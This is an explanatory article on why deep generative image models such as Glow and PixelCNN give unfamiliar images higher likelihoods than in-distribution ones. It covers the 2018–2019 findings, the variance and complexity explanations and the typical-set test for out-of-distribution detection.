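# Why generative models fail to detect out-of-distribution images: density estimation error or a flawed task definition

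## What it means to detect unfamiliar inputs with a density model

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding, usually from a single input, whether that input came from a different distribution than a model's training data. The training distribution, or a sample from it, is in-distribution, and any other distribution whose samples a detector should flag is an out-distribution. The task matters because a classifier returns an answer for every input, including inputs that belong to none of its classes. A natural approach is to learn a probability distribution from the training data and flag any input to which it assigns a low value. Deep generative models, which are neural networks that represent a probability distribution over inputs such as images, seemed well suited to this. But from 2018 onwards, researchers found that these models often assign higher values to unrelated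 images than to images like those in their training set. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the models or the approach is at fault.

### Bishop's proposal

The usual starting point is Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Industrial users hesitated to rely on a neural network because nobody could show that its outputs would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs, those that differ significantly from the training data, as an important source of errors, and demonstrated his method for detecting them on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase pipelines.

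His reason for turning to density comes from the way such networks learn. As Hodge and Austin (2004) explain in a survey of outlier detection, training minimises a squared error whose reducible part is

$$\int \big[y(x;w)-\langle t\,|\,x\rangle\big]^2\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where $y(x;w)$ is the network's output, $\langle t\,|\,x\rangle$ is the average correct output for the input $x$, and $p(x)$ is the density of inputs. Where $p(x)$ is large, a wrong output costs a great deal and training tends to remove it. Where $p(x)$ is close to zero, the network can be badly wrong at almost no cost. The density of the inputs is therefore a guide to how far to trust the network, and one can estimate it separately, for instance with Parzen windows, a method that places a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps.

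Density scoring flags $x$ when $p(x)$ falls below a threshold $\lambda$. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the common practice of setting $\lambda$ so that the accepted region holds a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%. They also point out that the rule can be interpreted as a threshold on the ratio of $p(x)$ to a uniform density. Dividing by a constant does not change the ranking of inputs, so density scoring is the right test if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space. That assumption may be tolerable for a handful of pipeline measurements, but it is much less plausible for photographs, since images drawn uniformly from the space of pixel values look like static.

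### Models that supply a density

Parzen windows need training points near every plausible input, and no collection of photographs is large enough to provide them. Even the small colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of animals and vehicles, contain 3,072 numbers each (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel). Deep generative models made density estimation feasible at this scale, and four families of them are relevant here.

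Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN, put the pixel values in a fixed order and predict each one from those before it. The product of the predicted probabilities, $\prod_i p(x_i\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, is the probability of the whole image.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) generate an image by drawing a short vector of hidden variables $z$ from a simple distribution and decoding it. The probability of an image is an integral over every $z$ that could have produced it. This integral is intractable, so VAEs instead compute a lower bound on the log-probability, using a second network that predicts likely values of $z$.

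Normalizing flows map each image invertibly to a vector of simple noise, usually Gaussian. If $f$ is the map and $p_z$ the density of the noise, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of the image exactly:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ expands the space around $x$. For example, suppose $f(x)=10x$ in one dimension and the noise is standard Gaussian. The noise density at zero is about 0.4, and the map stretches every interval tenfold, so the density of $x$ at zero is about 4. Flows for images, such as Glow, build $f$ from affine coupling layers, which make the determinant easy to compute. Each layer copies half of the values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The log-determinant of the layer is the sum of the log-scales.

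Diffusion models learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to an image until only noise remains. Training gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, as in a VAE. One can also rewrite the reverse process as a deterministic, invertible map between images and noise. This makes the model a kind of continuous flow and allows a direct but slow numerical estimate of the density.

In this literature, "likelihood" means the value that any of these models gives to a single input. This usage is loose. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) acknowledge in a footnote to *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a likelihood in statistics is a function of a model's parameters with the data held fixed, whereas here the parameters stay fixed and the input varies.

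Likelihoods of images are far too small to compare directly, so papers report bits per dimension,

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. Lower means higher likelihood. A model that treated every possible 8-bit image as equally probable would score exactly 8. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a reduced version of Glow that averaged 3.46 on CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.35 for the full-sized original. The difference looks trivial. Over 3,072 dimensions it comes to about 338 bits, which means that the larger model gives a typical test image a likelihood more than $10^{100}$ times higher.

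Researchers mostly score detectors by AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more normal than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Values well below 0.5 mean that the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order, as with the reversed likelihoods first reported in 2018.

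### What maximum likelihood training rewards

All four families train by maximum likelihood or by a bound on it: they adjust the parameters $\theta$ to raise the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$ over the training images. This brings the model closer to the true distribution $p^*$ in a specific sense. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p^*$ to the model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_\theta)=\int p^*(x)\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx=-H(p^*)-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^*}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

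Here $H(p^*)=-\int p^*(x)\log p^*(x)\,dx$ is the entropy of the true distribution. It does not depend on $\theta$, so raising the expected log-likelihood lowers the divergence by the same amount. The average log-likelihood over a large training set approximates this expectation. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree.

Because the integral is weighted by $p^*$, the density model shares the weakness that led Bishop to use density. A classifier is unreliable where training inputs are rare, since errors there add little to the training loss. Maximum likelihood training also penalizes a density model's errors only where training inputs occur. Elsewhere, the only constraint is that the model's total probability must equal one, so any probability it assigns to house numbers reduces what it can assign to animals and vehicles. The strength of that constraint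 depends on the difference between density and probability.

### Density and probability mass

A density is a value at a point. A region's probability mass is the integral of the density over that region, or the density times the region's volume if the density is constant. Suppose a distribution on the line puts 1% of its probability evenly on the interval from 0 to 0.001 and the other 99% evenly on the interval from 1 to 2. The density is 0.01/0.001 = 10 on the narrow interval and 0.99 on the wide one. Points in the narrow interval have about ten times the density of points in the wide one, even though only 1% of draws land in the narrow interval.

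In high dimensions, a region can have very high density and still hold almost no probability. A cube with sides of 0.9 in 3,072 dimensions has about $10^{-141}$ of the volume of a cube with sides of 1. If its density were $10^{100}$ times higher, it would still hold only about $10^{-41}$ of the larger cube's probability. A model could thus put extremely high density on some small region without ever producing a sample from it, while barely lowering its average likelihood on real data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact to develop an alternative to density scoring. The alternative is based on the typical set, the inputs whose log-likelihood is close to the distribution's average and which together hold nearly all its probability.

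Digital images are discrete, so a single image has a probability and not merely a density. Autoregressive models usually assign these probabilities directly. For flows, the standard practice is to add random noise to the pixel values during training, which Nalisnick and colleagues describe as imitating the integration step that turns density into probability. The same problem still arises with discrete images, because the number of images in a group takes over the role of volume. Each image in a small group can be more probable than any image outside it, while the group's total probability is still negligible.

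### Three sources of density estimation error

Density estimation error is any gap between the model's density and the true one. It has three sources, and they call for different remedies.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches $p^*$. For example, if the data form two Gaussian clumps of equal size, each with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3, a single Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood has its centre at 0 and a variance of 10. The fitted density peaks at 0 with a value of 0.126, while the true density there is about 0.004. At the centres of the clumps, the fitted density is only 0.08. Density scoring would therefore rate the middle of the nearly empty gap as the most normal point on the line, and more data or training would not help.

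Finite-sample error comes from having limited training data: the parameters that fit the sample best are not those that fit the whole distribution best. Optimisation error arises when training fails to find the best parameters available. Write $\theta^\circ$ for the parameters that minimise the divergence from $p^*$, $\hat\theta$ for those that maximise the likelihood of the training sample, and $\tilde\theta$ for those that training actually returns. Then

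$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_{\tilde\theta})=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_{\theta^\circ})}_{\text{misspecification}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_{\hat\theta})-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_{\theta^\circ})}_{\text{finite sample}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_{\tilde\theta})-\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|p_{\hat\theta})}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The optimisation term can be negative, since stopping early sometimes undoes part of the overfitting.

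Papers on this topic use "estimation error" in two senses. In statistics it often means finite-sample error alone, and Le Lan and Dinh use it in this narrow sense when they list "estimation, approximation, or optimization errors". Other papers use it for all three. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to estimation error, and they suspect a combination of the model's architecture and the maximum likelihood objective. More data alone might do little about that, so a reader who takes their phrase in the narrow sense will look for the wrong remedy.

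### The dispute as a counterfactual

The error account and the task-definition account differ on whether density scoring would work if the true density $p^*$ replaced the model. On the error account, it would work, because the method is sound and present models get the density wrong where it matters. On the task-definition account, it would still fail, because low density is not what makes an input OOD.

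Zhang and colleagues ask whether house numbers have high likelihood under the distribution that produced CIFAR-10 or only under the model. They favour the latter, mainly because they would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even in infinitely many attempts. If so, the CIFAR-10 and house-number distributions have disjoint supports, where a distribution's support is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability or density. The true density $p^*$ is then zero on every house number, so density scoring with $p^*$ reaches an AUROC of 1.

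Probability theory does not guarantee such a good result, however. If the out-distribution in the two-interval example consists of points between 0 and 0.001, density scoring has an AUROC of 0.005 even with the exact density. Proponents of the error account can reply that these points do occur in the training distribution, though rarely, so it is odd to call them OOD. Much of the dispute depends on whether the image datasets resemble this case.

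Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the two sets of images have disjoint supports, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to either set makes its density non-zero everywhere. This is a correct objection to strict disjointness, but it does less to show that density scoring would fail. With very little noise, the density at a house number would still be tiny compared with the density at an ordinary CIFAR-10 image. Their more serious argument, which does not require noise, is that the ranking of points by density depends on the coordinates used to describe them.

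The two accounts are also not strictly exclusive. A model may misestimate the density of house-number images, while even the true density would be poor at detecting images from some other out-distribution, so the answer to the counterfactual may differ between pairs of datasets.

Researchers cannot run the test on photographs because they have only a sample from $p^*$. For CIFAR-10, that sample is 50,000 training images in a space of $256^{3072}$ possible ones. Held-out likelihood does not show how close a model is to $p^*$. By the identity above, a model's expected bits per dimension equal the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence, both in bits and divided by $D$. The entropy of natural images is unknown, so researchers cannot tell how much of Glow's 3.46 is model error and how much is entropy. Even a precise value for the divergence would be an average over in-distribution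 images and would reveal little about the density at an image of a house number. Zhang and colleagues themselves call the assumption of disjoint supports untestable.

Researchers have had to work with substitutes for the true density. Some prove theorems about an idealised $p^*$, and others build artificial data whose density they know. Zhang and colleagues took a Glow model already trained on CIFAR-10, treated its distribution as the true one, and trained a second Glow on 40,000 samples from it. They could then compare detection under the "true" density with detection under an imperfect copy. This kind of experiment gives a definite answer, but only about the first Glow's distribution, including any density it wrongly places on images unlike its training data.

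## The failures reported in 2018 and 2019

The dispute grew out of a 2018 test in which Nalisnick and colleagues trained deep generative models on one set of images, then compared the likelihoods of held-out images from that set and images from a different one. For several common pairs of datasets, the unfamiliar images scored much higher, although the researchers had expected them to score lower.

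### House numbers and handwritten digits

The main experiments used the reduced version of Glow. One copy was trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN, colour photographs of house numbers in the same 32 × 32 format, as the out-distribution. Another was trained on FashionMNIST, 28 × 28 greyscale thumbnails of clothing, with the handwritten digits of MNIST as the out-distribution. The table gives average bits per dimension, where lower means higher likelihood, and includes the same models' results on two kinds of artificial image.

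| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same dataset | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Out-distribution (SVHN; MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Constant image (mid-grey; black) | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The average log-likelihood of SVHN is 1.075 bits per dimension higher than that of the CIFAR-10 test set. Over an image's 3,072 values, this is about 3,300 bits, or a likelihood higher by a factor of roughly $10^{994}$. The gap is nearly ten times the 338-bit difference between the reduced and full-sized Glow on CIFAR-10. For MNIST, the gap is about 880 bits over 784 pixels. Histograms of the individual scores show that the whole SVHN distribution is shifted towards higher likelihoods, so a few odd images cannot account for the higher average.

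SVHN images also receive a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images, by almost exactly one bit per dimension. Ordinary overfitting does not explain this result. It would raise the likelihood of the training images relative to all other images, but the CIFAR-10 training and test images differ by only 0.078 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained Glow on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and scored SVHN. A Glow model trained on ImageNet, a large, varied set of photographs, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. The difference was large for SVHN but modest for the two CIFAR sets.

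### What an explanation has to fit

The effect is asymmetric. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST images lower likelihoods than MNIST images. Density scoring therefore works in these cases but fails when the two datasets in each pair are swapped. Swapping them doesn't change how much they differ, so that difference alone cannot explain the failure.

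The model trained on SVHN averages 2.057 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, while the model trained on CIFAR-10 averages 2.389. The CIFAR-10 model therefore uses about 1,020 more bits per house-number image. The likelihoods do reflect the mismatch, but house numbers take so few bits to encode under either model that they still receive higher likelihoods than animals and vehicles. A detector cannot compare the two models' scores directly, since it would need a model of the out-distribution.

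Nalisnick and colleagues found the reversal on both main pairs with PixelCNN and VAEs, and they also saw it with RealNVP, an earlier flow. So the cause cannot be specific to invertible maps or to the looseness of the VAE's bound.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" examined the noise-density and log-determinant terms of Glow's log-likelihood separately. SVHN house numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the noise-density term, which is the order a detector needs, but their log-determinants were high enough to reverse that order. The log-determinant term seemed to be the cause, since maximising it favours maps that are sensitive to small changes in their input. The paper tested this with a constant-volume Glow, in which the coupling layers shift values but do not scale them. The determinant is then the same for every image and cannot affect the ranking, but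 SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

The likelihood curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 never crossed during training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows with different initial parameters left the gap almost unchanged, so a single bad training run is unlikely to be the cause. Neither check addresses misspecification, because models of the same class share the same limits on what they can represent.

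Constant images have the highest likelihood of all. Under the CIFAR-10 model, a uniform mid-grey image scores 0.589 bits per dimension, so its log-likelihood is about 8,800 bits higher than that of the average CIFAR-10 test image. Yet the model's samples look like rough CIFAR-10 photographs, not grey squares. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, count this as the second half of the puzzle: the models never generate the OOD images to which they assign higher likelihood. The two facts are compatible because a region of high density can contain very little probability mass. Good-looking samples are therefore no evidence that the density is sensible elsewhere.

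### Replications, and how common the failure is

Two other groups reported the reversal within months. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.075 on SVHN. Their VAE trained on FashionMNIST scored 0.423 on MNIST, also below chance. They found that this VAE reconstructed clothing well, but its reconstructions of digits were barely recognisable. Yet the pixel-by-pixel errors, which make up most of the likelihood, were about the same size for both datasets. A badly reconstructed digit can therefore receive as high a likelihood as a well-reconstructed shirt.

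Choi and colleagues' result with several models complicates the finding that ensembles do not help. They also trained five Glows, but they subtracted the variance of the five log-likelihoods from their mean. This score separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 perfectly. All five models presumably rank SVHN's house numbers too high, but how high varies from model to model, and averaging alone removes that variation. We would expect such variation if training left the density at house numbers poorly determined, so it gives some support to the error account. The support is limited because the score performs unevenly on other datasets.

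Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found the reversal with PixelCNN++, a refinement of PixelCNN. Their model, trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.158 on SVHN. Its AUROC was 0.748 on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, and close to chance, at 0.524, on CIFAR-100, which has different classes from CIFAR-10 but similar-looking images.

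These early papers tested few pairs of datasets, so it was unclear whether they had found a general rule or some striking exceptions. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *DOI*, tried 92 ordered pairs drawn from 14 datasets. They included only pairs that an ordinary classifier, trained on both datasets, could tell apart with an AUROC of at least 0.999. Likelihood failed on 28 of the 92, and its average AUROC was about 0.7 for each of the three kinds of model they used. With CelebA as the training set, its AUROC was 0.98 on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, and 0.02 on SVHN. Likelihood therefore works on some unfamiliar datasets and is reversed on others, so an account that predicted failure on all of them would be as wrong as the original expectation. The ensemble score of Choi and colleagues averaged between 0.75 and 0.84 on the same pairs, better than likelihood but far below its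 perfect result on SVHN.

### Smaller variance, higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues also offered a partial explanation, which they worked out for the constant-volume Glow. Let $q$ be the out-distribution. Its images have the higher average log-likelihood when

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)]>0.$$

The function $\log p_\theta$ is too complicated to average directly, so they replace it with its second-order Taylor expansion around a point $x_0$:

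$$\log p_\theta(x)\approx\log p_\theta(x_0)+g^{\top}(x-x_0)+\tfrac12(x-x_0)^{\top}H(x-x_0),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood at $x_0$ and $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The first term is the same for both distributions and cancels. If both also have their mean at $x_0$, the gradient term averages to zero, which leaves

$$\Delta\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\{H(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\},$$

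with $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ the covariance matrices. Only the curvature of the log-likelihood and the spread of the two datasets now matter.

In a constant-volume flow the log-determinant does not vary with the image, so all the curvature comes from the Gaussian density of the noise. That density falls away from its centre in every direction. If one treats the map $f$ as linear near $x_0$ and ignores correlations between pixel values, the result is

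$$\Delta\approx\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,\big(V_c^{\text{CIFAR}}-V_c^{\text{SVHN}}\big).$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\alpha_c$ is a number computed from the model's weights for colour channel $c$, and $V_c$ is the variance of the pixel values in that channel, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions with values scaled to between 0 and 1. The three channel variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, so the differences are 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5. Because all three differences are positive and squares cannot be negative, $\Delta$ is positive for any learned weights, except in degenerate cases where it is zero. The paper concludes that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that it has roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

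The formula fits several of the observations. Exchanging the two datasets reverses its sign, which matches the asymmetry. ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets compared, and a model trained on it gives higher likelihoods to SVHN and both CIFAR sets than to ImageNet. The formula also implies that reducing an image's variance should raise its likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the variance of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images by moving every pixel value towards 128, which makes the images greyer, the likelihood of both went up.

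Its assumptions are strong, however. The expansion is accurate only near $x_0$, the average image, and real photographs are far from it. The means are also only roughly equal, and Nalisnick and colleagues report that they differ by less than 38 grey levels at any pixel. On the 0-to-1 scale, the square of a difference near that limit is about 0.02, which is larger than the average difference in variance at a single pixel (0.012 in the first channel). At such pixels, the terms the formula neglects could outweigh the one it keeps.

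The claim that the result holds for all parameter values also needs qualifying, because it depends on treating the map as linear. A neural network computes each shift in a coupling layer from the other half of the values, so the map can be nonlinear. In two dimensions, for example, let $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1+t(x_2),\,x_2)$, where $t$ is a smooth function equal to 3 at $x_2=0$ and to 0 at $x_2=\pm1$, and let the noise be standard Gaussian. This map preserves volume everywhere. It sends the origin to $(3,0)$, where the log-density is 4.5 below its maximum, and leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ in place, where the log-density is only 0.5 below its maximum. Data concentrated at the origin have the same mean as data split evenly between the other two points, and a smaller variance, but a lower likelihood. Constant-volume flows can therefore reverse the order in principle, even if the ones trained on CIFAR-10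 did not.

Even without this qualification, the result holds for every parameter setting, whether or not $p_\theta$ is close to $p^*$, so it concerns the model class and not the true density of photographs. If the true density ranks animals and vehicles above house numbers, the formula describes a form of misspecification. But smaller variance can produce the same reversal in a perfect model. Suppose that the true distribution is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the model matches it exactly. Gaussian data with the same mean and four-fifths of the variance, roughly the ratio of SVHN to CIFAR-10, have an average log-likelihood higher by $3072\times0.2/2\approx307$ nats, or 443 bits. The log-likelihood of an in-distribution sample has a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so density scoring would rank the out-of-distribution input above the in-distribution one in almost every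 pair. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) took up this possibility in their typical-set explanation. In the 2018 paper they left the matter open, suggesting both that models may need better inductive biases and that high-dimensional likelihoods may have a fundamental limitation.

For PixelCNN++ there is direct evidence that the ranking is not fixed by the model class. Hendrycks and colleagues took their trained model and fine-tuned it for two epochs with a second dataset of outliers, drawn from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures from the web. The added loss for a pair of images was

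$$\max\{0,\ N+\mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{in}})-\mathrm{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\},$$

where $\mathrm{nll}$ is the negative log-likelihood and $N$ the number of pixels. It vanishes once the outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds that of the CIFAR-10 image by at least one unit per pixel. The AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.158 to 0.758, although SVHN was not the source of the outliers. The architecture can therefore represent a density that usually ranks house numbers below CIFAR-10 images. Maximum likelihood training on CIFAR-10 alone did not find one. The improvement is also less useful than the AUROC suggests: a threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers would still flag 86.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

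### Likelihood and compressed size

Variance does not explain in general why constant images get the highest likelihoods. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored 12 datasets. They made two of these themselves, one with every pixel value drawn at random and one with a single random colour per image, repeated across all the pixels. At any given pixel, the two artificial sets have the same mean and variance, so a formula that uses only per-pixel variances would give them equal likelihoods. It would also put both below CIFAR-10, because their summed variance is higher, at about 85 per channel. Yet the single-colour images had the highest average likelihood of the 12 datasets and the random ones the lowest. The two sets differ in how their pixels relate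 to one another, which the formula ignores because it assumes that pixels are uncorrelated.

Between these extremes, the datasets with the highest likelihoods are Omniglot (handwritten characters), MNIST and FashionMNIST, all greyscale with large areas of empty background. SVHN is next, then CIFAR-10, followed by other colourful photographs with detailed backgrounds. Serrà and colleagues proposed that an image's likelihood falls as its complexity rises. They measured complexity by the size of the image file after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. Across all the datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood ranged from −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10 and from −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST, depending on the model and the compression format. Pooling the datasets probably makes these correlations stronger, since artificial sets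 at both ends of the scale widen the range.

A model's negative log-likelihood in bits is, up to rounding, the length of the code that an ideal compressor based on that model would produce. Formats such as PNG save space by exploiting the similarity of neighbouring pixels. A model trained on photographs also gains a great deal of likelihood by learning this similarity, which is even stronger in an image of a house number on a plain background than in one of a dog on grass. It remains puzzling why the features specific to dogs and trucks contribute so little by comparison.

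To isolate complexity, Serrà and colleagues took random images, replaced each block of pixels with its average, and scored the results with a model trained on CIFAR-10. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew from one pixel to the full 32 × 32. They infer that complexity plays a major role, because only the block size changed. But averaging also shrinks the variance. The average of four independent values has a quarter of the variance of a single value, and the average over a full image is close to mid-grey every time. The experiment therefore fits the variance explanation just as well. The comparison of single-colour with random images is better evidence, since it holds the variance at each pixel fixed.

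They also suggest that replacing the likelihood with compressed size would give almost the same detector. The AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 support this for only some datasets. Both columns treat high values as out-of-distribution, so a low AUROC means that the out-distribution images tend to score as more ordinary than the CIFAR-10 images.

| Out-distribution | Negative log-likelihood | Compressed size (PNG) |
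|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.414 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 |
| Random pixels | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On SVHN, compressed size and the model's likelihood fail in the same way and almost equally badly, although the general-purpose image format contains no information about CIFAR-10 and the deep network was trained on it. Traffic signs and faces compress better than CIFAR-10 images, so on them compressed size does worse than chance, while the likelihood does somewhat better than chance. The model has therefore learned something specific to CIFAR-10, but differences in image complexity can outweigh it. Serrà and colleagues built a score that corrects for complexity by subtracting the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood.

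*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that image complexity also strongly affects the likelihood bounds of diffusion models, especially the terms for low levels of added noise, where only fine detail is missing from the image. *Resultant* (2024) points out that complexity cannot explain the failure when the two datasets are about equally complex. For example, CIFAR-100 images compress about as well as CIFAR-10 images, and the likelihood hardly separates them, with an AUROC of 0.582 for Glow and 0.526 for PixelCNN++.

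## The typical set explanation, from 2019

Variance and compressibility help predict which images will receive high likelihoods, but they don't settle whether a high likelihood should count as a sign that an input is normal. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues argued that it should not, because samples may almost never come from the region where the density is highest.

### Why samples avoid the peak of a Gaussian

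The typical set comes from information theory. A sequence of $N$ independent draws $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from a distribution $p$ belongs to the typical set if

$$\left|\,-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)-H(p)\right|\le\epsilon,$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. By the law of large numbers, the average approaches $H(p)$ as $N$ grows. For large enough $N$, the typical set therefore holds more than $1-\epsilon$ of the probability.

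That theorem is about long sequences of draws, but an OOD detector usually receives one image. Nalisnick and colleagues connect the two by considering distributions with independent coordinates. The log-density of a point is then a sum over its coordinates, so a single point in 3,072 dimensions behaves like a sequence of 3,072 draws.

A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions shows the effect. Its log-density is

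$$\log p(x)=-\frac d2\log 2\pi-\frac12\|x\|^2,$$

which is highest at the centre. The squared length $\|x\|^2$ is a sum of $d$ independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. With $d=3072$, these are 3,072 and about 78. Samples therefore lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$ from the centre, give or take 0.7. Substituting the Gaussian's entropy into the definition with $N=1$ gives the same shell, or annulus:

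$$\tfrac12\big|\,\|x\|^2-d\,\big|\le\epsilon.$$

The log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats above the average for a sample, but there is very little volume near the centre. The volume of a thin shell of radius $r$ grows as $r^{d-1}$, and this volume times the density peaks at $r=\sqrt{d-1}$. If the Gaussian is centred on a uniform grey image, that image is the most probable point, but no sample resembles it. Nalisnick and colleagues saw a parallel in their FashionMNIST model, which gives its highest likelihood to an all-black image but does not generate one.

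### A perfect model that fails

Let $P$ be the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and let $Q$ have the same mean but a variance of 0.25 in every coordinate. Suppose the detector has the exact density of $P$ and must flag samples from $Q$.

The expected squared length is 3,072 under $P$ and 768 under $Q$. The log-density of $P$ is therefore higher on $Q$'s samples by an average of

$$\tfrac12(3072-768)=1152\ \text{nats}.$$

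The log-density has a standard deviation of about 39 nats under $P$ and about 10 under $Q$, so the two groups do not overlap in practice. Density scoring ranks nearly every sample from $Q$ as more normal than nearly every sample from $P$, and its AUROC is below $10^{-290}$. A two-sided test instead flags inputs whose log-density is far from $P$'s average in either direction. About 99% of samples from $P$ fall within 101 nats of the average, so a threshold at that distance gives about 1% false alarms and catches essentially all of $Q$.

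If $Q$ were also known, the best test would flag the inputs with the highest ratio of $Q$'s density to $P$'s. The logarithm of this ratio is a constant minus $\tfrac32\|x\|^2$, so the best test flags the shortest vectors, which have the highest density under $P$. If $Q$ had a variance of 4 instead, the best test would flag the longest vectors, as density scoring does. The two-sided test handles both cases and doesn't require knowledge of which one applies.

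Like the earlier Gaussian with four-fifths of the variance, this example proves that density scoring can fail with a perfect model, but it doesn't prove that photographs behave this way. It assumes that the out-distribution lies within the support of the training distribution, which critics later disputed for the image datasets. The narrow shell also depends on the coordinates being independent. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) say they know of comparable concentration results for only two classes of distribution. These are distributions with a log-concave density, whose logarithm never curves upwards, and stationary ergodic processes, which are sequences with stable long-run statistics. Neither class describes photographs in general.

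### The typicality test

Nobody can derive the typical set of a deep generative model analytically, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimate it from likelihoods. Their test takes a batch of $M$ inputs and decides whether the whole batch is OOD:

1. Estimate the entropy $\hat H$ as the average negative log-likelihood of the training images.
2. Draw 50 batches of $M$ images, with replacement, from a held-out validation set. For each, compute the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and $\hat H$.
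3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these 50 distances.
4. Compute the same distance for the new batch, and flag the batch if the distance exceeds the threshold.

The first three steps happen before deployment, so testing a new batch requires little computation beyond its likelihoods. The table shows the share of out-of-distribution batches that the test flagged. For these Glow models, the test also flagged at most 2% of in-distribution batches.

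| Glow trained on | Out-distribution | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

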